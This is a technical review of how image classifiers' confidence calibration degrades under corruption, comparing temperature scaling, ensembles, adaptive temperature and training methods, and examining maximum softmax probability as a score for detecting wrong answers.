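*Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-100-C. Before any correction, the ECE was 0.108 on clean images. Averaged over 15 corruptions, it was 0.157 at severity 1, 0.226 at severity 3 and 0.330 at severity 5.

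If the transformer was overconfident throughout, its accuracy fell about 22 points more than its confidence between clean images and severity 5. Accuracy could have fallen by 30 points and confidence by 8, for example, or accuracy by 50 and confidence by 28. We can't tell which from the ECE alone, and Chakraborty and colleagues don't list accuracy or mean confidence by severity.

The average also hides large differences between types of corruption. At severity 5, the ECE was 0.170 for brightness and 0.182 for zoom blur, but 0.497 for reduced contrast, 0.555 for Gaussian noise and 0.572 for impulse noise. Higher severity does not always make calibration worse. Under frosted-glass blur, the ECE was 0.310 at severity 1, 0.272 at severity 3, 0.430 at severity 4 and 0.398 at severity 5.

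Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report both accuracy and ECE for satellite and aerial images. They kept 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into features) fixed and trained a linear classifier with a softmax output on top of each, using clean images from four datasets. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

They found overconfidence in almost every model, and it grew with severity. Adding ECE to accuracy therefore gives a good estimate of mean MSP on the corrupted images. The figures below are averages over all 16 encoders:

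| Corruption and severity | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated mean MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Motion blur, 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Motion blur, 5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Cloud, 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise, 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise, 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Confidence fell in every case, but by much less than accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy dropped by 69 points and confidence by roughly 15 to 22. Under the heaviest sensor noise, accuracy dropped by 76 points and confidence by no more than about 12.

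The two rows for sensor noise come close to a decisive test of the two views, because accuracy there approaches chance. If the networks had assigned equal probability to every class, the mean MSP over these four datasets would have been about 0.07, but it was about ten times that. It also stopped falling between severities 3 and 5, even though accuracy fell by nearly half. For sensor noise, the view that networks stay confident on inputs they cannot classify accurately is much closer to the truth.

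ECE varied widely between encoders, though. Under cloud at severity 3, it was only 0.09 for Swin-Tiny, a transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs, and 0.59 for Prithvi, which was pretrained on satellite images. A baseline with untrained filters had the highest ECE, 0.94 under the heaviest sensor noise, which is possible only if nearly all its answers were wrong and nearly all had an MSP close to 1. This fits Pearce and colleagues' idea that trained filters weaken the features of unfamiliar images, although a single baseline is weak evidence.

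Lehmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the encoders' features. The arrangement of the features changed less under corruption in encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images than in those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The similarity between clean and corrupted features was about 0.82 for the satellite and aerial encoders and 0.61 for the photograph encoders, on a scale where 1 means no change. The satellite and aerial encoders also had higher average ECE at every severity of every corruption, although the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images.

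If the features hardly change, the linear classifier's confidence should hardly fall. But the similarity measure ignores the overall scale of the features, so they could all have shrunk together without affecting it. Panopticon's features also changed little, yet it was the least overconfident encoder by one measure. The groups of encoders also differed in architecture and training methods. Many encoders for ordinary photographs are pretrained on blurred and recoloured images, which could by itself make their confidence more responsive to corruption.

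### Large pretrained models

Some newer image models appear to become better calibrated as corruption gets more severe. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six models on ImageNet-C, with 19 corruptions at five severities. Calibration error rose steadily with severity for the three older designs, ResNet, ViT and Swin, but fell for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which benefit from newer training methods and extensive pretraining.

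These newer models were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, so its mean MSP was about 0.77. Hekler and colleagues found that corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. In the newer ones, confidence fell by less than accuracy, which at first offset the underconfidence and improved ECE.

Suppose a model's confidence starts 9.4 points below its accuracy and falls by 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost, as in Su and colleagues' comparison. The gap would then narrow by 0.4 points for each point of accuracy lost, and the model would become overconfident once accuracy had fallen by more than about 24 points. In the actual tests, some of the newer models did become slightly overconfident under corruption, while ConvNeXt remained underconfident even when the corruption was severe.

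The ConvNeXt design doesn't guarantee this caution. Su and colleagues trained a smaller ConvNeXt from scratch, and it was already overconfident on clean images of the 25 ImageNet categories, with 91.3% accuracy and a mean MSP of 95.4%. Lehmann and colleagues added a new linear classifier to a large pretrained ConvNeXt, and the model's ECE rose from 0.048 on clean images to 0.54 under the heaviest sensor noise. Training, including that of the final classifier, seems to matter at least as much as architecture.

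For models that answer questions about images, video or sound, the evidence is less direct. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave ten such models multiple-choice questions about a video, a sound recording and a text that all described the same thing, such as a barking dog. They measured confidence as the MSP over the five answer options when a model's logits were available, and otherwise as the probability of the chosen answer.

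When Al Nazi and colleagues replaced all three inputs with unrelated material, mean confidence stayed between about 60% and 100%, although human annotators judged that the right response was almost always to abstain. But they swapped the content without degrading it, and a clear video of the wrong animal is more like an unseen subtype than a blurred photograph.

*Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-4V on degraded images. On its easier set of questions, accuracy slipped as the corruption got worse, while confidence stayed fairly stable and was above accuracy at every severity. However, the models stated this confidence in words, which need not match their internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes itself as the first comparison of stated confidence and internal probabilities on the same predictions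 under image degradation.

### The missing measurements of spread

Almost none of this work reports the spread of MSP values. Su et al. give mean confidence, while Lehmann et al. and Chakraborty et al. give ECE by severity. Hekler et al. add reliability diagrams, which plot the accuracy in each confidence bin but don't normally show how many answers each bin contains.

Very different spreads of MSP can have the same mean. The matched corruption in Su and colleagues' test lowered the mean MSP on the 25 ImageNet categories to about 0.75. With 25 classes, the standard deviation could then be anywhere from zero, if every image had an MSP of 0.75, to 0.42, if about three quarters of the images had an MSP of 1 and the rest had the minimum of 0.04. If answers were accepted only when their MSP was above 0.9, none would be accepted in the first case and about three quarters would be in the second.

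Su and colleagues give one figure on how MSP values spread out, in a discussion of how to choose bins. On the 25 ImageNet categories, 80% of predictions for familiar subtypes had an MSP above about 0.93, compared with 50% for unseen subtypes. However, these were clean photographs, and there is no matching figure for corrupted ones.

The same uncertainty affects the satellite results. An estimated mean MSP of 0.75 under heavy sensor noise could come from moderately high confidence on every image or from near-certainty on most of them. Only near-certainty on most images would fit the strongest form of the view that networks stay confident.

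Filling this gap should take little work, because anyone who has computed an ECE already has the MSP of every image. Ovadia and colleagues released their models' predictions, so other researchers could calculate the standard deviation for each corruption and intensity without training a new network.

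## Can recalibration or model averaging keep confidence accurate under corruption?

Recalibrating a network on clean images rarely keeps its confidence accurate once the images are corrupted. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks works better, as do some methods that adjust the correction for each image or change how the network is trained. All of these methods leave some calibration error under severe corruption.

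### Fitting one temperature

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. To choose $T$, you take $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on and find the value that minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct labels:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(z_i / T),$$

where $z_i$ holds the logits for image $i$ and $y_i$ is its correct label. There is only one number to estimate, so a small sample is enough. Lehmann and colleagues used 400 clean images per dataset.

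Setting the slope of this loss to zero shows what the fit does. At the best temperature,

$$\text{mean of } \sum_k p_k z_k \;=\; \text{mean of } z_y .$$

The left side is the average logit the correct class would have if the network's probabilities were right, and the right side is the average logit it actually has. In an overconfident network the left side is usually larger than the right, and a higher $T$ reduces it by moving probability away from the predicted class.

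Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ keeps them in the same order, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change. With two classes, the ranking of images by MSP doesn't change either, because the division scales every margin by the same factor. With more classes, a few pairs of images can swap places. For example, logits of (3, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.909 and logits of (2, 0, −20) give 0.881. At $T = 2$ these become 0.691 and 0.731. For the first image, two other classes gain probability as the temperature rises, while for the second only one gains a noticeable amount.

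### Why clean data give the wrong temperature

In the two-class noise model described earlier, the temperature that makes the unchanged model match the ideal one can be calculated exactly for each corruption:

| What the corruption does to the input | Temperature needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Adds noise, standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.0 | 4 |
| Adds noise, standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 9 |
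| Divides the input by four, no noise | 0.25 |
| Adds noise up to 1.5, then divides by four | 2.25 |

The temperature fitted on clean data is 1, which leaves the model unchanged. The noisier data in the third row require a temperature of 9, but using 9 on clean data would lower mean MSP to about 0.70, when accuracy is 0.977. A temperature fitted on a mixture of the two would fall between 1 and 9, leaving the clean inputs underconfident and the noisy ones overconfident. Pure shrinkage requires the opposite correction, a temperature below 1.

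A temperature fitted on clean images therefore helps under corruption only by luck. If the network is overconfident on clean images, $T$ is above 1 and lowers confidence everywhere, which offsets some of the overconfidence on corrupted images. If it is well calibrated on clean images, $T$ is close to 1 and confidence barely changes. If it is underconfident on clean images, as some large pretrained ImageNet models are, $T$ is likely to be below 1 and worsen any overconfidence under corruption.

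The satellite-image study looks like the second case. Lehmann and colleagues' classifiers had an average ECE of only about 0.04 on clean images, so there was little to correct. Under cloud at severity 3 of 5, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Results elsewhere vary widely. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of an ordinary DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100-C from 0.412 to 0.133, but raised the ECE of the same kind of network from 0.258 to 0.362 on the corrupted version of Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. Temperature scaling also made calibration worse in Ovadia and colleagues' advert-click test, where the median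 ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.113.

### Averaging several networks

On images, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling beat plain MSP but lost much of its advantage as the corruption got stronger. Ensembles held up better. An ensemble here is ten networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights, whose softmax outputs are averaged. These are the ECE values over all 80 corrupted versions of each test set:

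| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MSP | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed 61% of the median calibration error but only 38% at the upper quartile. The ensemble removed 62% at the upper quartile, and 68% on ImageNet. It also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. Most of the gain came from the first five networks, although increasing the number to 50 still helped a little. Doubling one network's filters didn't help, so extra size alone doesn't explain the result.

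Averaging helps because it lowers confidence mainly where the networks disagree. By the inequality used earlier for lost information, the MSP of the averaged output can never exceed the average of the separate MSPs. Suppose five networks each give an MSP of 0.95 on two images in a two-class problem. If all five choose the same class for the first image, its averaged MSP is still 0.95. If three choose one class and two choose the other for the second image, its averaged MSP drops to 0.59. Temperature scaling would treat the two images identically, because a single network gives both of them 0.95.

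Averaging doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake. In the two-class noise model, five networks trained on clean data would all learn roughly the same rule, $8x$, and would all be overconfident. Shared mistakes may also explain why ensembles did less well on satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues trained five output layers on one fixed encoder, so all five received the same features. For one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 under cloud at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5.

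They also tried a Gaussian-process output layer, which averages over a distribution of output layers that fit the training data. These layers give similar outputs for features like those in training and different outputs for other features, so the method provides a variance estimate for each input, which a standard network lacks. Under the approximation mentioned earlier, a margin of 4 gives an MSP of 0.982 with no variance and 0.79 with a variance of 20.

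Under heavy cloud, this layer roughly halved overconfidence at similar accuracy, but on clean images it tripled the ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108. For someone who expects mostly clean images, it would therefore worsen calibration on most inputs and help only on the few cloudy ones. The layer was also harder to train, and its first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

### Cheaper ways to average

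An ensemble of five takes five times the training, storage and computation of a single network. Dropout needs only one set of weights, but each image must be run through the network many times with random units switched off. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs. Applying dropout only before the last layer takes much less computation, but on CIFAR-10-C it was no better than plain MSP, with a median ECE of 0.136.

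Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, leave every unit in their image classifiers switched on but randomise its activation function. In both training and testing, each unit applies either its usual function or SiLU, picked at random. If the usual function is ReLU, the two have similar shapes, but SiLU is smoother. The final output is the average of five runs.

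This method needs no corrupted examples. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was 0.009, the same as that of an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and its accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 94.9% for the ensemble. Using five runs instead of one lowered the ECE from 0.026 to 0.009 but took about 3.6 times as long. On MiniImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet, the method was better calibrated than the ensemble (ECE of 0.031 against 0.039) but less accurate (66.9% against 70.5%).

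Sarhangzadeh and colleagues tested the method on clean images and on unrelated datasets, but not on noise or blur, so it remains a candidate. In their analysis, the ReLU and SiLU differ by at most 0.278, when the unit's input has a magnitude of about 1.28, and by only 0.03 when the magnitude is 5. A corruption that produces unusually strong activations, as impulse noise did on photographs of faces, might therefore cause little disagreement at the units responsible for the mistake. Small differences can still grow through later layers, so only a test on corrupted images would show whether this is a problem.

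### A different temperature for each image

Quantile-adaptive temperature scaling, from Chakraborty and colleagues, gives less confident answers a higher temperature. It ranks each image's MSP against those of a clean calibration set. If $q$ is the share of calibration images with an MSP no higher than this one, the temperature is

$$T = a(1 - q) + b, \qquad a, b > 0.$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ on clean images only, using the same loss as for an ordinary temperature. If both are 1, an image with higher confidence than 95% of the calibration set gets a temperature of 1.05, and one with higher confidence than only 10% gets 1.9. The predicted classes stay the same, and the extra computation is negligible.

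The method ranks each image's MSP against those of clean images, so if a corruption shrinks the logits, the image's MSP and rank fall and its temperature rises. A modest drop in confidence therefore triggers a further reduction, which is probably why the method works. However, a corrupted image whose MSP stays near 1 keeps its high rank and gets almost no extra correction. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the method's robustness to ranks staying stable when a corruption rescales all the logits, but this doesn't quite fit the formula, in which shrinking an image's logits lowers its rank.

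They tested it on CIFAR-100-C with the vision transformer whose uncorrected errors appeared in the previous section. The figures are ECE, averaged over 15 corruptions:

| Severity | Uncorrected | One temperature | Quantile-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.226 | 0.199 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.293 | 0.099 |

The improvement is large, and greater than that of a competing method that had access to samples of each corruption (0.156 at severity 5). The error still quadrupled from clean images to severity 5, where it reached 0.187 for Gaussian noise and 0.203 for impulse noise.

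The ordinary temperature scaling baseline may be too weak for a fair comparison. A single temperature should do well on clean images like those used to fit it, but here it lowered the ECE only from 0.108 to 0.094. The small improvement is surprising because temperature scaling helped a lot on CIFAR-100-C in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though they used a different network.

More flexible versions of the formula did not help, because extra parameters fitted on clean data mostly capture details of that data. With ten separate segments instead of one straight line, the ECE was almost the same on clean images but higher at severity 5 (0.106 instead of 0.099).

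### Training with less fine detail

Zhang and colleagues instead change how the network is trained. They argue that corruptions mostly alter fine detail, and that networks become overconfident because they rely on it. Their method, frequency-aware gradient rectification, removes fine detail from a random share of the training images. It splits each of these images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, rounds off the fine ones and rebuilds the image.

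Training on filtered images has a side effect: the network becomes underconfident on clean ones. To prevent this, the method computes two gradients at each step. The first, $g$, would improve classification on the mixture of filtered and unfiltered images. The second, $c$, belongs to a loss that measures miscalibration on the unfiltered images. If the two conflict, so that $g \cdot c < 0$, the method replaces $g$ with

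$$g - \frac{g \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\, c.$$

This removes the part of the step that would worsen calibration on clean images and keeps the rest. For example, if $g = (3, -1)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, the step becomes $(3, 0)$. Calibration on clean images is guaranteed not to worsen only for small steps and for the training images.

Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes to ECE:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C |
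|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.115 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Gradient correction only | 0.022 | 0.186 | 0.030 | 0.275 |
| Both | 0.007 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 0.105 |

Filtering alone gives nearly the same error on clean and corrupted images. It makes the network underconfident on clean images, so much of its benefit under corruption probably comes from lowering confidence everywhere. Adding the gradient correction fixes the underconfidence on clean images with little or no increase in error on corrupted ones.

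In the main comparison, with DenseNet-121, the full method had an ECE of 0.090 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.235 for ordinary training, and its accuracy was one point higher. On CIFAR-100-C, the ECE fell from 0.412 to 0.085. Much of the improvement on CIFAR-100-C comes from the method's main loss function, dual focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies by a large margin. Dual focal loss alone gave an ECE of 0.100. With a small pretrained vision transformer, dual focal loss alone did slightly better than the full method (0.043 against 0.047).

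The method adds about 18% to training time and nothing at test time. It uses no examples from the test corruptions, but its filter rounds with scaled versions of the standard JPEG tables, so at least one of the 15 test corruptions, JPEG compression, is not really new to the network.

### Training on noisy copies

An earlier method, which Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis published in 2021, makes a network give similar outputs for clean and noisy copies of the same image. For each training image $x$, it draws a noise strength $\sigma$ at random between 0 and a maximum, adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ of that strength, and minimises

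$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \, D\bigl(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Varying the strength keeps the network from adapting to one particular level of noise.

This penalty raises confidence on noisy images towards its clean level, but it improved calibration because accuracy rose much more. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images under impulse, shot and speckle noise, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 90.9% and ECE fell from 0.293 to 0.039. Nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, so mean MSP must have risen from about 0.90 to about 0.95. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under noise rose from 30.6% to 68.4% and ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.078. Accuracy on clean images dropped by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100.

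The method needs corrupted examples, but it generates them itself. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis left Gaussian noise out of the test, but the other kinds of noise are similar to it. The benefit was smaller when all types of corruption were included. AugMix, an older method that trains on random mixtures of image edits such as rotation and contrast changes, was better calibrated than the new method in three of four comparisons. Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images in all four.

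Similarly, training on artificial corruptions, as AugMix does, doesn't necessarily prepare a network for other changes. AugMix was the most accurate method on CIFAR-10-C in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, at 82.5%. But on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the test images come from a different hospital, it was less accurate than ordinary training (71.0% against 86.8%) and had a higher ECE (0.170 against 0.122).

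### Tracking lost accuracy or lowering confidence everywhere

A classifier can have a low calibration error under corruption and still be inaccurate. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also tested adversarial training, which trains on images altered to fool the network. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it had an ECE of 0.017, less than half that of their own method, but its error rate was more than twice as high (20.7% against 9.1%). A variant of adversarial training called TRADES showed no overconfidence on the same dataset, but it was underconfident on both clean and noisy images, with ECEs of 0.167 and 0.148.

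How much the calibration error grows with severity is a better guide to whether a method keeps confidence accurate under corruption than the level of the error. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100-C, ECE rose by 0.222 between clean images and severity 5 without correction, by 0.198 with a single temperature, and by 0.076 with the quantile-adaptive method. The single temperature mostly lowered confidence slightly everywhere, while the adaptive method made confidence follow accuracy much more closely.

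Brier scores, which also reflect how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, favour ensembles. Ovadia and colleagues report these medians over the corrupted images, where lower is better:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MSP | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.349 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.667 |

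On ImageNet, dropout more than halved the median ECE, so its confidence matched its accuracy better on average. But it made the Brier score, which measures the overall quality of the predicted probabilities, slightly worse. The ensemble improved both measures, partly because it classified more images correctly.

The spread of MSP alone can't show whether recalibration or model averaging keeps confidence accurate under corruption. Raising the temperature widens the spread whenever most values are close to 1, as halving the margins did in an earlier example, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong. A wider histogram after recalibration is therefore not evidence that the network has become better at detecting corruption.

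For someone who cannot retrain the network, the quantile-adaptive temperature has the best results so far among corrections that keep every answer, and it adds almost no computation. Ensembles have a stronger record across datasets but take about five times the computation. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested an ensemble under corruption, so it isn't clear whether their methods would match one, or how much an ensemble would gain from adding them.

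## Does maximum softmax probability still separate right answers from wrong ones?

On corrupted images, MSP still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it separates them less well than on clean images. In tests by Kalita and Singh, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.920 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.835 over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The drop was larger under noise than under other corruptions.

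### The original error-detection results

Hendrycks and Gimpel argued in 2016 that MSP is misleading as a probability but useful as a ranking. They trained classifiers on images and text, then compared the MSP of right and wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers | Mean MSP of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
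| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech in news articles | 3.7% | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The mean confidence of wrong answers is a poor guide to how well MSP ranks right answers above wrong ones. The digit classifier had the highest confidence on its wrong answers, but it also had the best ranking because its confidence on right answers was even closer to 1. The film-review classifier had the worst ranking, even though it was less confident in its wrong answers.

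High confidence on wrong answers is also weaker evidence of bad calibration than it looks. In the two-class noise model described earlier, the ideal classifier is perfectly calibrated and 97.7% accurate on clean data, but its mean MSP on mistakes is still 0.75. Any classifier that is usually right, and whose confidence reflects that, will make some of its mistakes with high confidence.

Even when AUROC is high, many low-confidence answers can be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured what share of the flagged answers were errors, averaged over increasingly loose cut-offs. For MNIST this was 48%, far above the 1.7% expected from flagging answers at random, but about half of the flagged answers were still correct.

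### How overlap limits the ranking

The AUROC depends on how far the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Take a two-class problem, where ranking by MSP and ranking by logit margin give the same order. If the margins of right answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and those of wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_r - \mu_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_w^2}}\right),$$

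where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With a gap of 3 between the means and standard deviations of 1.5, the AUROC is 0.92. If the gap shrinks to 2, it drops to 0.83. If the gap stays at 3 but the standard deviations grow to 2.2, it also drops to 0.83.

A wider spread of MSP values does not by itself make right answers easier or harder to separate from wrong ones. Halving every margin also halves the gap and the standard deviations, so the AUROC stays at 0.92, even though the MSP values move away from 1 and usually spread out.

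The spread can also grow just because more answers are wrong. If $a$ is the accuracy and both groups have standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of all the margins together is

$$\sigma^2 + a(1-a)(\mu_r - \mu_w)^2.$$

The first term is the variation within each group, which causes overlap. The second comes from the distance between the groups, which lets MSP rank right answers above wrong ones. With a distance of 3 and $\sigma = 1.5$, the overall standard deviation is 1.64 at 95% accuracy and 2.10 at 60%, but the AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. A histogram of all the MSP values mixes the two kinds of variation, which can't be separated without labels.

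### A threshold chosen on clean images

Someone who wants to act on the ranking has to pick a threshold, usually with clean data. Suppose right answers have a mean margin of 6 on clean images and wrong answers a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold of 4.5, which is an MSP of 0.989, accepts 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens to that threshold when accuracy drops from 95% to 60%. (A few of these invented margins fall below zero, which real margins cannot do, but this doesn't affect the comparison much.)

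| Images | Mean margin, right and wrong | Standard deviation | AUROC | Answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 81% | 1.0% |
| Corrupted, margins unchanged | 6 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 57% | 11.2% |
| Corrupted, smaller gap | 5 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 44% | 14.4% |
| Corrupted, more variation | 6 and 3 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 55% | 18.0% |
| Corrupted, all margins halved | 3 and 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.4% | 0.1% |

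In the second row, the ranking is as good as before, but the error rate among accepted answers is eleven times higher because there are more wrong answers to accept. The last row has the same AUROC and almost no accepted errors, but the classifier rarely answers. The third and fourth rows also have the same AUROC, yet one accepts more answers and makes more mistakes. You therefore can't tell from an AUROC measured on corrupted images whether an old threshold is still safe.

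### The best ranking any score could give

Some loss of ranking is unavoidable, because corruption makes it harder to know which answers are right. The two-class noise model shows how much. Its unchanged model was badly overconfident, but it ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal classifier, since both give more confidence to values of $x$ further from zero. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each class and $A = \Phi(1/\sigma)$ is the accuracy, the AUROC for both works out to

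$$\frac{\Phi(\sqrt{2}/\sigma) - A^2}{2A(1-A)}.$$

The AUROC of MSP is 0.96 on clean data ($\sigma = 0.5$) and falls to 0.80 at $\sigma = 1$, 0.71 at 1.5 and 0.57 at 5. No other score computed from $x$ could do better. A drop in AUROC under corruption therefore doesn't prove that MSP has become a worse measure of confidence. However, the confidence values can be far too high even when the ranking is optimal.

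Heng and Soh (2025) show in *Know When to Abstain* that MSP is the best possible score for deciding which answers to accept if, for every input, it equals the true chance that the answer is right. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to decide between two hypotheses. This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which a constant MSP can satisfy without ranking the answers at all. Any score that puts inputs in the same order as the true chance works equally well, which is why overconfidence doesn't make the MSP of the model above any worse for choosing which answers to accept.

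Real networks don't meet this condition, and on problems with many classes the logit margin can rank right answers above wrong ones noticeably better than MSP does. Heng and Soh tested EVA, a large pretrained image model, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using an error measure that is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. On clean images, the error was 0.256 for MSP and 0.161 for the margin. On a mixture of clean and ImageNet-C images, it was 0.215 for MSP and 0.163 for the margin. A likely reason is that small probabilities on hundreds of other classes can together lower the MSP even when the runner-up is far behind. On Amazon reviews, MSP ranked slightly better than the margin.

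Mixing the two sets adds many easy comparisons between a right answer on a clean image and a wrong answer on a corrupted one, so MSP's better score on the mixture doesn't mean that corruption improved the ranking.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier with a perfect ordering of its own answers, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. At 60% accuracy, a perfect ordering would let the classifier answer 60% of the inputs without a mistake, or 80% with 75% accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the results fell further below this ideal as the corruption became more severe. Part of the shortfall comes from images too ambiguous for any score to sort. The rest comes from the classifier's limits and from its poor ranking of answers, which temperature scaling barely changes.

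### Fourteen networks on CIFAR-10-C

Kalita and Singh used 14 publicly released networks that other people had trained on CIFAR-10: four ResNets, four VGGs, and two each of MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and RepVGG. They tested all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at all five severities, with three random samples of 1,000 images per network. Differences between a network's three samples therefore reflect the choice of images, not variation in training.

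Over all the corruptions, MSP had an AUROC of 0.835, about as good as that of any score computed from a single run of the network. Entropy reached 0.837. Four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and given a new last layer for CIFAR-10 showed a similar drop. Their AUROC for MSP fell from 0.883 to 0.815 with six custom-made corruptions.

Noise did much more damage than the average suggests. On the four noise corruptions (Gaussian, shot, speckle and impulse), the logit margin had an AUROC of only 0.753, and mean MSP exceeded accuracy by an average of 0.38, the largest overconfidence of any family of corruptions. This overconfidence is consistent with the behaviour of the unchanged model in the two-class noise example.

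Kalita and Singh wanted to know whether their consistency check could do better, on the idea that a sound answer should survive small, harmless changes to the image. The six changes were a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, a slight blur, faint noise and JPEG compression. If $S$ is the share of them that leave the answer the same and $D$ is the confidence deviation, the consistency score is

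$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D).$$

An image that keeps its answer under five of the six changes, with an average shift of 0.1 in its MSP, scores 0.867.

On clean images, the check did worse than MSP, which it was meant to improve on. Its AUROC for the 14 networks was 0.904, compared with 0.920 for MSP, and it scored higher than MSP in only 3 of 42 runs. The gap was wider for networks with frozen features and a new last layer: 0.819 against 0.876 for convolutional networks and 0.855 against 0.891 for transformers, averaged over four datasets. Adding the consistency measures to a statistical model that already used MSP and the margin changed the model's AUROC by about 0.001.

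### Why consistency adds almost nothing on clean images

A small change can alter the answer only if the margin is small enough. Suppose the change moves the logits by a vector $\Delta$. For another class to catch up with the winner, the difference between their two entries in $\Delta$ must be at least as large as the original margin $m$. The difference between two entries of a vector is never more than $\sqrt{2}$ times its length, so an answer can change only if

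$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|.$$

For logits of 5 and 3, the margin is 2. Lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 produces a tie. This change has length $\sqrt{2}$, exactly at the limit.

Whether an answer changes therefore depends mostly on the margin, which the network already provides, and on how far the logits move. The check can add information only if the logits of right and wrong answers move differently even when the clean logits are the same. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting images into ten groups with similar margins. Within the groups, how far the logits moved separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. On clean images, the check is a noisier way to measure the margin and takes more computation.

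Averaging the predictions for several versions of an image did help. With horizontal flips and two-pixel shifts, the mean confidence reached an AUROC of 0.939 for the 14 networks. Averaging reduces the noise in each class probability estimate, whereas the consistency check measures only how much the estimates disagree.

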